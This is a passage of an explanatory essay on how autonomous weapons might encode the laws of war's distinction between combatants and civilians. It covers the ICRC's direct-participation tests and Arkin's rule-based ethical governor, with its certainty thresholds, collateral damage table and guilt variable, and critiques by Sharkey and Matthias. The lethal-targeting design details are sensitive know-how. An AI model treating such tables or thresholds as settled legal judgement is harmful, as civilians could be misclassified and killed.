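# Encoding the distinction between combatants and civilians in autonomous weapons

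## Who may be attacked, and what a weapon would have to tell apart

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its central rule on targeting, the principle of distinction, is that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Soldiers and commanders have traditionally applied this rule by looking at a person or a building and deciding what it is.

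An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention, so nobody assesses the particular person before it fires. To comply with the principle of distinction, either its designers must build the difference between a lawful target and a protected person into the machine, or its users must pick a time and place in which mistakes are very unlikely. Researchers have proposed building the difference in with written rules, with classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples how to label sensor data) and, more recently, with language models that reason about the law. How promising these approaches are depends on what the law requires an attacker to tell apart, which is much more complicated than telling soldiers from civilians.

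### The categories of person

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I, a supplement to the 1949 Geneva Conventions that states adopted in 1977, chiefly for wars between states. Article 48 requires the warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol. The American law-of-war scholar Michael Schmitt, in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, regards these provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Similar customary prohibitions apply in wars against non-state groups.

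Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who belongs neither to the armed forces nor to a *levée en masse*, meaning inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms as an invader approaches. The treaties on civil wars and insurgencies do not expressly define civilians, and no treaty explains what taking a direct part in hostilities means. The *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) is the most detailed attempt to fill both gaps. It was published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting IHL. The guidance sorts people roughly as follows.

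| Person | What puts someone in the category | When the law allows a direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a state's armed forces | Formal membership, normally visible in uniform and insignia | At any time during active duty, unless hors de combat |
| Member of an organised armed group | A "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities | At any time while the role lasts, unless hors de combat |
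| Civilian | Belonging to neither kind of force | Never |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | A specific hostile act | Only while the act lasts |
| Person hors de combat ("out of the fight") | Surrender, capture, wounds, sickness or unconsciousness | Never, unless the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape |

"Combatant" is a convenient word for both soldiers and fighting members of armed groups, though lawyers often reserve it for people who have a legal right to fight in a war between states. Combatants may be attacked because of their status or role, even between battles, whereas civilians lose their protection from attack because of their conduct, and only while that conduct continues. Status and conduct require different evidence, so a weapon that detects one reliably might detect the other poorly.

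In a regular army, status depends mostly on enlistment. Cooks and clerks count as combatants even if their jobs never require them to fight, while medics and chaplains have special protection. Soldiers who leave active duty and return to civilian life become civilians again, including reservists until the army recalls them.

Membership is harder to determine in armed groups than in state forces. Armed groups rarely enrol anyone formally, their members often wear no uniform, and people join by choice, under compulsion or through clan and family. The ICRC therefore judges membership by a person's function in the group. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and arms smugglers may work for a group for years and remain civilians, as long as their role does not also include direct participation in hostilities. But a recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can count as a member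 before committing any hostile act. Appearances can mislead, since a fighter asleep at home without a weapon may be a lawful target, while a smuggler carrying rifles to a storehouse for unspecified future use generally is not.

The ICRC and Schmitt disagree about how this scheme applies to independent armed groups. In a war between states, the ICRC treats an armed group as part of the armed forces only if it belongs to one of the warring states, at least through tacit agreement. On this view, members of an independent group count as civilians under the law of that war, although their fight may amount to a separate conflict with its own rules. Schmitt objects that the ICRC took this requirement from the rules on prisoners of war, where it makes sense for states to care who fights on their behalf. He argues that targeting should depend on whom the group is fighting against, so members of an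 independent militia that attacks an army are the enemy. Two states could therefore agree on what a weapon's camera shows a militiaman doing and still disagree about his legal category.

### The three tests for direct participation

Whether a civilian loses protection from attack depends on the particular act that person commits. The ICRC's Guidance contains three tests, and the act has to meet all of them.

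To meet the *threshold of harm*, an act must be likely either to damage the military operations or capacity of a party to the conflict, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects protected from attack. The harm need not occur, and the act need not be violent. Tapping the enemy high command's telephones and clearing the enemy's mines both meet the threshold. A civilian who merely refuses to serve as an army's lookout does not meet it, whatever the reason.

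*Direct causation* requires that the act cause the harm in one causal step, or that it form an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that directly causes the harm. The second possibility exists because modern attacks involve many people. In a drone strike, for example, both the person who marks the target and the person who controls the missile take a direct part. A civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position at the front almost certainly takes a direct part too, but one who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port does not. The test does not depend on whether the contribution was indispensable. Civilians who supply food to armies keep their protection even though armies cannot fight without it, while a civilian who is one of several lookouts in an ambush loses protection even if the ambush would have worked without that person.

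*Belligerent nexus* is the requirement that the act be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Villagers meet it if they block a road so that retreating insurgents can escape government troops. Refugees who fill the same road may delay an army as effectively as a barricade would, but they do not meet the requirement because helping one side is not their purpose. Civilians who use necessary and proportionate force to defend themselves against soldiers who loot or murder do not meet it either, since otherwise an unlawful attack would turn its own victims into lawful targets.

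The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives an example in which this last test determines whether a civilian may be attacked. The civilian steals weapons from a military base. The theft may well meet the threshold of harm, because it deprives an army of equipment, and it directly causes that loss. If the thief wants the weapons for personal gain, there is no belligerent nexus and the thief keeps protection from attack. Guards may still use force, but under the stricter standards of law enforcement and self-defence. If the thief takes the weapons to help the enemy, the theft is direct participation and the guards may attack for as long as it lasts.

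A sensor pointed at the fence could record the same person, crates and route out in both cases. In the ICRC's 2009 text, belligerent nexus means the objective purpose of the act. The experts whom the ICRC consulted agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably establish a civilian's private motives during operations. The test is whether an observer could reasonably perceive the act, in its circumstances, as designed to help one side against the other. This is more manageable than establishing motives, but it may still depend on who is waiting in the truck, where earlier thefts ended up, or what an informant reported last week. A person planning the attack may have that information, but a weapon has it only if someone has supplied it in a form the weapon can use. The ICRC's 2025 paper lists intent alongside status, conduct and causality among the things an attacker has to assess.

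The tests are influential, but they are the ICRC's interpretation and not treaty law. About forty experts took part in the project that led to them, and the discussions were contentious. Schmitt, one of the participants, says that a significant number asked the ICRC to remove their names after seeing the draft, as he did himself. The ICRC published the text without naming any participants and with the caveat that it is "an expression solely of the ICRC's views". Schmitt credits it with real advances but thinks it repeatedly gives humanity too much weight against military necessity, so he expects states to treat it sceptically.

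Some of the disagreements concern ordinary wartime conduct. The ICRC classes assembling and storing a roadside bomb in a workshop as indirect participation, and planting or detonating it as direct participation, but the experts were divided on whether bomb-making by armed groups could sometimes count as preparation for a concrete attack. They also disagreed on when civilians who voluntarily shield a military target lose their protection. Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, noted in 2019 that the meaning of direct participation, the criteria for a person's status and the evidence needed to set aside civilian protection were all still open to debate.

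In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) consider a new case in which a civilian gives an autonomous hacking system a broad goal and then walks away while the system works out its own attacks. They argue that the "one causal step" standard fails here because the system generates the harmful decisions after the human has disengaged. Treating the launch as an integral part of a larger operation does not help either, because that idea requires other human contributors. The civilian would then be in the same class as a weapons researcher, which seems wrong for someone who has launched an attack. A person who lays a mine does count as a direct participant, which Saito and colleagues attribute to that person having fixed the operative decisions in the device beforehand.

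A team writing software for a weapon would have to take a position on these disputes over bomb-makers, human shields and independent militias, or ask the state buying the weapon to take one. The weapon could then follow its instructions perfectly and still attack people whom another state's lawyers consider civilians.

### Changes of status and cases of doubt

A civilian can lose protection from attack and later regain it. Under the ICRC's reading, direct participation covers the act itself, preparations that form an integral part of it, and the journey there and back. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for a specific attack counts even if the aircraft will not leave until the next day. Participation ends once the person has physically separated from the operation, for instance by hiding the weapon and going back to other activities. A civilian who later joins another attack loses protection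 again, a pattern lawyers call the "revolving door". Critics dislike it because it favours people who farm by day and fight by night, but the ICRC defends it as a deliberate part of the law because past participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. The revolving door does not apply to people whose fighting role is continuous, which is one reason the line between a group's members and its occasional helpers matters.

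A combatant's status can change even faster. A soldier firing a rifle is a lawful target, but ceases to be one if a wound leaves them unconscious a moment later. The ICRC observes that status may change "within seconds", and that wounded people behave in many different ways. Some lie still, some gesture incoherently in pain, and some move towards the enemy's lines to get medical care. Surrender can also be hard to recognise because there is no single agreed way of signalling it. Once a soldier is wounded and unconscious or has surrendered, the uniform that helped identify them as a lawful target is no longer evidence that they are one. Attackers must therefore do everything feasible to verify a target beforehand, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the person is protected.

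Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian to presume that they are. The ICRC applies the same approach to doubt about whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation, and to doubt about whether someone has joined an armed group. It requires the level of certainty that is reasonably achievable in the circumstances, rather than the certainty needed in a criminal trial. The circumstances include the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a wrong decision would probably cause to the attacker's own forces as well as to civilians. A machine that acts on probabilities needs a numerical threshold, which the rule does not provide.

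### Military objectives by nature and by use

The principle of distinction covers objects as well as people, and objects can be much easier to tell apart. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian.

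Tanks, fighter jets, warships and military radars are military objectives *by nature*, because their contribution to the fighting is inherent and varies little from day to day. Other objects qualify only *by use*, such as a hotel while troops are staying in it, or by location or intended purpose, such as a bridge enemy forces are about to cross. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has temporarily requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle makes an effective contribution only during that use, and attacking it afterwards would be unlawful. Article 52(3) contains a presumption of civilian status, like the one for people, for objects that normally serve civilian purposes.

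Sensors can recognize purpose-built military equipment more easily than civilian objects that have become lawful targets because of how they are being used. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a particular type of military submarine is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for one. But a weapon that looks for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Better image recognition would not necessarily help, because the trucks may be the same model.

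An object and the people inside it can also differ in legal status, so correctly identifying the object does not settle theirs. In the ammunition example, the truck travelling from the factory to the port is a military objective, but its civilian driver has done nothing to lose protection. An attacker may strike the truck only after counting the driver's probable death in the proportionality assessment, which separately checks that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

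### Autonomous weapons and target profiles

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by how they work, not by how advanced they are. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement, weight or a radio signal. The weapon applies force when the measurements match a *target profile*, which is a general description in terms a sensor can read. The profile for a military vehicle might combine an infrared signature with a speed and a direction of travel.

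A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to be autonomous under this definition. A landmine qualifies, though its target profile may be little more than pressure on a plate. Some systems that shoot down incoming missiles also qualify, as do certain "loitering" munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target. A missile that only steers itself towards a target a person has already chosen does not qualify.

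The definition also excludes decision support systems, which propose or rank targets for a human who then decides on the attack. They may use the same technology as an autonomous weapon, since one image classifier could either draw a box on an analyst's screen or trigger a warhead. But with decision support, a person at least has the chance to consider information the software lacks, such as the informant's report about the stolen weapons, whether or not they use it well. A record of accurate recommendations is therefore evidence of how well the software recognizes targets, but only weak evidence of how it would perform with nobody checking.

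The users of an autonomous weapon do not choose the specific person or object that will trigger a strike, and they probably do not know exactly when or where it will happen, but they still bear the legal duties. In the ICRC's view, which not everyone shares, the attack begins when a human activates the weapon, so the users must judge then whether every strike that might follow would be lawful. This is feasible if the targets' legal classification is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. An enemy warship will probably still be an enemy warship in an hour, but users cannot assume that the classification of a rifleman, who may be wounded by then, or of a villager carrying something will stay the same.

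In October 2025, the ICRC said militaries generally used autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians and nearly always with a human supervisor who could intervene. Mines were the main exception, and they did enough harm that states agreed treaties restricting or banning them. The ICRC also saw militaries moving towards using autonomous weapons against a broader range of targets and in more situations. The hardest questions about distinction concern weapons whose target profiles describe people.

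Such profiles have to rely on what Article 36 calls "proxy indicators", meaning contours, features or gestures that stand in for a certain kind of person. A firearm is the obvious candidate, but civilians in many conflict zones own guns, and guards and police officers carry them at work. Article 36 argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make someone a valid target, even combined with data on the person's clothes, gestures, height and location. This is perhaps too sweeping for a conventional battle between uniformed armies, where clothes alone can be strong evidence of status. It is much more convincing for a war against an armed group without uniforms, where all of these details might fit a civilian as well as a fighter.

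### Observation, recognition and judgement

The legal scholar Elliot Winter, in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction in the International Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), divides distinction into observation, recognition and judgement. Observation is gathering information about the surroundings. Recognition is identifying what that information shows, such as a person, a rifle, a uniform or a tank. Judgement is using those identifications to decide whether a person or object is a lawful target at that moment.

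The balance between recognition and judgement varies from case to case. Deciding whether to attack a tank in open desert is nearly all recognition, and the remaining judgement is small enough for someone to make in advance. With the thief at the fence, a camera may capture everything there is to see, and software may correctly recognise a civilian carrying military rifles, but that doesn't settle whether anyone may shoot. The wounded soldier falls somewhere between, because a motionless body behind a wall is hard to see properly and it is also hard to decide what a movement means.

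This division also helps to compare the technical proposals, which attempt different things. A better sensor improves observation. A classifier trained on more pictures may recognise rifles or uniforms more reliably, but a label such as "armed man" is not yet a legal conclusion. People who write explicit rules try to make the judgement beforehand and store it as conditions for the machine to check, whereas a language model would have to reach a conclusion from the facts it receives at the time. The question for each is whether it can supply the judgement that the law requires, or whether it works only where recognition leaves very little to judge.

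## Ronald Arkin's ethical governor: a rule-based check before firing

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to give an armed robot written rules of war. In 2006 he proposed a three-year project to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000, far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants, according to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*. Arkin spent the first year surveying military people, roboticists and policymakers, the second designing software, and the third building a prototype and testing it in simulation. The software's main component is the *ethical governor*, a program that checks each attack a robot is about to make and blocks any that would break a rule.

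The governor carries out judgement, the last of the three stages of distinction, after observation and recognition. It receives statements about a scene and applies rules to them. How far it applies the principle of distinction therefore depends on how much of the legal analysis was already done in producing those statements.

### Between the controller and the weapon

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as a "bolt-on component" between the controller, the software that chooses a robot's actions, and the machinery that carries them out. It is named after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. When the controller selects an attack, the governor permits it, replaces it with an acceptable alternative or blocks it. If the governor intervenes, it also notifies the robot's planning software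 and the human operator of the rule the attack would have broken.

In the tests, the controller was set to fire by default at every enemy it identified, so all the restraint came from the governor and its effect was easy to see. The team expected a robot in real use to have some restraint built into its controller too.

### How the governor stores rules and evidence

Each rule is a record that the team calls a constraint. This one, from the prototype, protects cultural property:

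| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | Target discriminated AND target within proximity of a cultural landmark |

The software evaluates only the logical form. The descriptions let an operator read why the governor blocked an attack, and the activity field lets people switch a rule on or off for a mission. The full design also has a field that sorts constraints into classes such as discrimination and proportionality.

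*Long-term memory* holds constraints from the laws of war, which persist from one mission to the next. Changing them requires special permission with two keys. *Short-term memory* holds the rules of engagement, which are a military's instructions on when its forces may or must use force in a particular operation. They add prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside a designated "kill zone", and obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys.

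To evaluate a constraint, the governor needs true-or-false statements about the scene, such as "target within kill zone" and "target is discriminated". An *evidence generator* produces them from sensor data, mission information and outside intelligence, and posts them on the *evidence blackboard*, a store that the rest of the governor can read. The generator recomputes them every time the controller proposes an action.

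"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The perceptual system is supposed to label everything it detects with a pair of values (*p*, *λ*), where *p* is a class such as combatant or noncombatant and *λ* is the certainty of that label. Before the mission, people set a threshold *τ* for each class. Suppose they choose 0.9 for combatants (an invented figure, since the team recommends none). A person labelled a combatant with a certainty of 0.93 counts as discriminated. If the certainty is only 0.85, the person does not, and the robot may not fire. It could move closer or keep watching until the certainty rises.

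### The order of evaluation

The algorithm runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a human has assumed responsibility. It then goes through four steps.

1. The certainty that the target belongs to its class must reach the threshold.
2. Every active prohibition must come out false. A single true one blocks the attack.
3. At least one active obligation must come out true. Otherwise the robot holds its fire, even though nothing forbids the attack.
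4. A search must find a weapon and a release position that keep collateral damage acceptable.

The third step is stricter than the law, which allows attacks on combatants but does not require them. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan defend it in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* as a way of assigning responsibility. Before a mission, the operator has to read each obligation and tick a box to accept it, so every attack can be traced to an instruction that a particular person accepted.

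The terms "prohibition" and "obligation" come from *deontic logic*, the logic of what agents must, may and must not do. In standard deontic logic, an action *a* is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, or F(*a*) = O(¬*a*), and permitted if it is not forbidden, or P(*a*) = ¬O(¬*a*). Anything obligatory is then also permitted, so a system that had established an obligation to fire would not need to check the prohibitions separately. The governor does need to check them, because its rules come from different sources and can conflict. A commander may order the robot to attack every convoy in an area, and one of the convoys may have parked next to a hospital. The governor evaluates prohibitions first, which gives the law priority over the order.

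The prototype used simpler logic than this vocabulary suggests. It combined true-or-false statements in a small interpreter written in the programming language Lisp. Arkin and colleagues considered first-order predicate logic, a standard logic without special operators for duty, sufficient for weapons because the laws of war and rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. Arkin told Fondazione Bassetti that he chose to work on war robots rather than babysitting robots because "the law is clear", though he added that the interpretation of a situation may not be clear.

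Other researchers relied more on formal logic. In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed robots that act only when they can prove, from an ethical code that humans have chosen, that the action is permissible. At the US Naval Postgraduate School, Don Brutzman and colleagues wrote constraints into the mission plans of unmanned vessels, so that software could check the orders for contradictions before departure.

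### Weighing damage against military necessity

The search in the fourth step begins with the weapon most effective against the target. It goes through the positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest. If firing from even the least damaging position would do too much harm relative to the target's importance, the search repeats with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

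The ethical governor uses a table to limit collateral damage. A person ranks the military necessity of the target from 1 to 5, and the table gives the most collateral damage allowed at that rank.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
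| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

These values and the prototype's weapon statistics are hypothetical. The law has no such scale. The table replaces the proportionality assessment with twenty answers that the designers chose in advance, and at rank 5 it allows damage in even the highest category.

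The team describes the search as minimising collateral damage, but the published algorithm does this for only one weapon at a time. It stops at the first weapon that yields an acceptable result, so it can choose a large bomb without testing whether a small missile would destroy the same target with less harm to civilians.

### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, its laboratory's robot simulation software. In two of the scenarios, an unmanned aircraft flies a set route over two kill zones and is authorized to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The first zone contains a cemetery, and the second contains a hospital and an apartment building. The team gave the expected targets a military necessity value of 2.

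In the first scenario, which the team based loosely on a real event, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in the cemetery, and the controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator posts that the target is a group of soldiers, that the robot has discriminated it, that it is within the kill zone and that it is close to a cultural landmark, because the designers classed the cemetery as one. The statements about discrimination and the landmark together make the cultural property prohibition true, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason. It does not use the obligations or the damage table.

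In the second scenario, the aircraft identifies an enemy convoy with the hospital close by to the west, the apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the obligation to attack enemy convoys does apply, so the governor searches for a position from which to release a 500-pound guided bomb. It rejects positions that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition covers medical facilities, and positions that would damage the crowded apartment building, because the casualties would be too high for a target of this importance. It selects a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, deaths the table allows as low collateral damage.

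In the simulation, the hospital and the apartment building both survive. A rule that military necessity cannot outweigh protects the hospital, but the apartment building's survival depends on the convoy's rank, which someone entered before the aircraft took off. If the rank had been 5, the table would have allowed high collateral damage, and the search could have accepted a position that destroyed the building, possibly killing its residents.

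### If the funeral took place elsewhere

In the first scenario, the governor stopped the attack because the funeral was near a cultural landmark. If the same soldiers held the funeral in a field, still inside the kill zone but far from any landmark, the prohibition protecting cultural property would not apply. If the mission included an obligation to attack groups of soldiers, as it does for convoys, the governor would then look for a weapon and a release position. Any relatives and clergy among the mourners would count only as potential collateral damage, and only if the robot recognised them as civilians. With a military necessity of 2, the robot could fire as long as it classed the expected harm as low.

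This might be lawful, because soldiers do not gain protection from attack by going to a funeral, and an attacker may accept some civilian deaths if they are not excessive. In the original scenario, the governor blocked the attack because of where the soldiers stood, not because of the funeral. It would also have blocked the attack if they had been firing mortars from between the graves, even though cultural property can lose its protection when soldiers fight from it.

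The designers could add a prohibition on attacking funerals, but the evidence generator would then have to work out what a group of people is doing, which is much harder than finding a cemetery on a map. The team's published prohibitions for these missions concern kill zones, cultural property and hospitals, all places that planners can mark beforehand. Checking for these places is still useful, since people also forget what is on the map.

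### How the robot knows who is a combatant

In both scenarios, the statement that the robot had discriminated its target was available from the start. Arkin and colleagues assume that accurate target discrimination is achievable, but acknowledge that it is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". The simulation therefore tested whether the governor follows its rules when it has correct information, not whether a robot could get that information on a battlefield.

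The assumption also covers a legal judgment. The design treats "combatant" as a perceptual class, like "tank" or "truck", but whether someone is a combatant is a legal conclusion. The difference is small for a uniformed soldier in a conventional battle. But to label the civilian who carries stolen rifles out of a military base correctly, somebody has to apply the ICRC's tests for direct participation, and none of the team's published constraints does this. The governor receives the answer to the hardest part of distinction as an input, then applies rules about hospitals, landmarks and kill zones.

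A single certainty value makes this difficult to notice. If the perceptual system reports "combatant, 0.93", the remaining doubt might be about whether the object in someone's hands is a rifle, or about whether carrying a rifle in this village makes a person a lawful target. A better camera could remove only the first doubt, but the threshold applies to both in the same way.

The governor can also fail to protect soldiers who have surrendered or been wounded. The algorithm has a branch for such targets, in which the robot treats the person as a noncombatant and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner. It reaches this branch only after a prohibition has come out true, so the evidence generator must already have recognised the surrender or the wound. If a soldier collapses behind a wall and the sensors miss the injury, no statement about it appears on the blackboard, the relevant prohibition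 presumably comes out false, and the governor treats the unconscious soldier like a healthy one.

The robot may fire only if it has positive evidence that a person is a combatant, which is a cautious default. Once it has that evidence, however, the person remains a target until there is positive evidence of surrender or injury. Designers could reverse the second default by requiring the robot to confirm that a target is still able and willing to fight. That would be safer, but the governor does not provide a reliable way to confirm it.

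### The guilt variable

Arkin's wider design includes a component called the *ethical adaptor*, which responds to mistakes after a strike. The robot compares the collateral damage it detects with its earlier estimate. If the damage is significantly worse than estimated, or if people criticise the strike, a variable named guilt increases. Guilt cannot fall during the mission unless an operator overrides it. The robot loses access to each class of weapon when guilt passes the threshold for that class, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. When guilt reaches its maximum, all weapons stay off until people have reviewed what happened, though the robot can still do reconnaissance.

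The increase is *a*(*β* − *θ*), where *β* is a weighted total that includes casualties and excess damage to civilian buildings, *θ* is a threshold set for the robot at the start, and *a* is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the mission becomes more important. A civilian's death therefore adds less guilt on an important mission than on a minor one. Arkin and colleagues say they chose the numbers arbitrarily to demonstrate the idea.

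In one simulated mission, a robotic helicopter bombs an enemy unit after estimating that no civilians will be harmed. Ground forces then find two dead noncombatants, the robot detects serious damage to a nearby civilian building, and its guilt value rises. This correction depends on soldiers being close enough to examine the dead and identifying them correctly. If the robot had mistaken two farmers for fighters and nobody had checked, it would have recorded two dead combatants and no error in distinction.

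### Noel Sharkey's objections

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, one of the governor's most persistent critics, calls it a "back-end system" in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) because it relies entirely on information from systems that nobody has yet built. It has no sensors of its own and cannot tell a baby from a wounded soldier. He also says it has no inference engine, but the prototype's Lisp interpreter does draw simple inferences. His main point is still correct, and it agrees with what Arkin's team says about its own assumptions.

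Sharkey and Arkin disagree about whether somebody will eventually supply the missing information. Sharkey suspects that human-level discrimination, which requires common sense, may be computationally intractable. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects robots to do better than soldiers one day, partly because they can have a wider range of sensors and combine data from more sources. A robot also does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure. Even so, he lists perceiving combatant status among the "daunting problems remaining" and says it is too early to tell whether the work will succeed.

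Arkin's argument about self-protection is the best of these. A robot that doesn't need to protect itself can wait, and may see whether a man reaching into his coat pulls out a pistol or a phone, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. Extra sensors would also help it observe. But neither waiting nor extra sensors give the robot a way to decide whether a man who brings food to insurgents and sometimes keeps watch for them is a combatant, and Arkin does not explain how more data would settle this.

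His other reply is to limit where the robots operate. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that his team never tried to capture all the laws of war, and that such systems belong in narrow roles in high-intensity wars between states, not in counterinsurgency. This avoids many cases where a person's status is unclear. But one of his examples is clearing buildings, where families may be hiding and cornered soldiers may try to surrender, so a narrow task can still require difficult distinctions.

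Sharkey also distinguishes an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce collateral damage, which military software already helps with. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given the expected civilian deaths and the military advantage. In his example, munitions are used near a school with 200 children, and good software might reduce the number killed to fifty without showing that the attack was justified. The governor's search addresses the easy problem. Its table produces an answer to the hard one only because people have already ranked the target and decided how much harm each rank can justify.

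Sharkey also objects to the language, borrowing the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for programmers' habit of naming parts of a program after what they hope it will do. McDermott suggested replacing such names with a meaningless one, such as G0034, to see whether the program still seems to understand anything. If "Target discriminated" is renamed G0034, the cemetery scenario can be described accurately, though much less impressively, as showing that the program holds fire when G0034 and a statement about a landmark are both true.

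Sharkey compares an "ethical" robot with a thermostat that the law requires a care-home owner to install because he has been letting residents freeze. People made the moral decision, and the thermostat only carries it out. Arkin's team says that its guilt variable does not mean the robot feels guilty. Amanda Sharkey later raised a similar concern, finding that researchers often called robots "ethical" when their behaviour had more to do with safety. These are reasons to describe the governor as a safety mechanism and judge it by how often it works, but they are not objections to installing one that keeps bombs away from hospitals.

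### Andreas Matthias's objections

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias criticizes the idea of a governor, arguing that the comparison with a steam engine hides a conflict of interest. The owner of an engine wants the governor to work, but a military also wants to win, and a governor that applied the rules impartially would sometimes help the enemy. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias concludes that independent outsiders would have to design such software and that the public would have to be able to inspect it.

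This conflict could matter at several points in Arkin's design. A military under pressure could keep every prohibition in place and still make the governor more permissive, by lowering the certainty threshold for combatants or ranking more targets at 5. As a safeguard, changes to the laws in long-term memory need the two-key permission. If an operator wants to override the robot's decision not to fire, two people have to approve, and the system sends a report to military lawyers. But everyone involved belongs to the military that wants the target destroyed, so these measures protect less well against recklessness by the military as a whole than by a single operator.

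Matthias also objects that the public cannot examine the code. Arkin told Fondazione Bassetti that his research was unclassified and that he was free to discuss it with anyone. That answers the objection for the prototype, but a military that adopted the design could still keep its own rules of engagement, thresholds and rankings secret, and these would determine much of the robot's behaviour.

Another objection is that rules of engagement contradict themselves. Matthias takes his example from the rules for the Kosovo conflict, which Arkin quotes in a book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects, while another makes enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets, which, as Matthias reads it, includes airliners. The governor's design partly addresses this by checking prohibitions before obligations. If the evidence generator identifies an aircraft as civilian, the robot does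 not fire, whatever the second rule requires. The contradiction becomes dangerous if engineers use the second rule to define "enemy aircraft" for the perceptual system, because that system could then label an airliner as an enemy aircraft before the governor checks the rules.

Matthias also thinks that the governor leaves out conscience and dissent. He points to Germans who saved lives by refusing orders under the Nazis. Arkin and colleagues maintain that a robot should refuse unethical orders, and the governor does block attacks that its constraints forbid. However, it cannot refuse an order that every official rule allows, as a soldier can, so it offers little protection against a government whose rules are criminal.

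Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns from experience, its operator can no longer predict its behaviour and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Arkin's team replied that the governor's rules are explicit, that people can inspect them, and that any changes through learning happen between missions, with an explanation to the operator. This reply is convincing for the rules, but it does not cover the perceptual system, which today would probably rely on a classifier trained on examples. An operator can read and accept the obligation to attack enemy soldiers, but has no comparable list of reasons why the classifier labels one person a soldier and another a farmer.

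### What became of the governor

The project ended around 2010. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin later said he had handed in the work with "little or no feedback" from the Defense Department. He told Weng that the system was a proof of concept and "was not intended to be fielded", though he hoped others might use its ideas.

Arkin's group also adapted the governor for health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, and caregivers who can no longer read the patient's expressions may become less sympathetic. A robot steps in when the patient or caregiver starts shouting or walks out, following rules from occupational therapy instead of the laws of war. Arkin told Weng that it was hard to recognise when someone's dignity was being violated. Outside his group, the governor became a general pattern in machine ethics, and Slocombe and Dennis (2021) use the term "governor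 modules" for components that check a system's possible actions against a predetermined code.

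## Whether the distinction can be written down as rules

Arkin's governor applied its rules to targets already labelled as combatants. To automate the labelling with rules as well, engineers would have to write more of them, to determine from sensor readings who is a combatant, who is a civilian and who has surrendered. Whether anyone could write such rules is a question of *codifiability*, meaning whether a finite set of rules, stated in advance, can fully capture a judgement.

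### The argument from codifiability

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that no set of rules can capture moral judgement. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) lays out their reasoning in two premises. The first is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if such judgement can be written down as rules, and the second is that it cannot be. Purves and colleagues conclude that no machine can exercise moral judgement, and they present this as a limit on all future AI.

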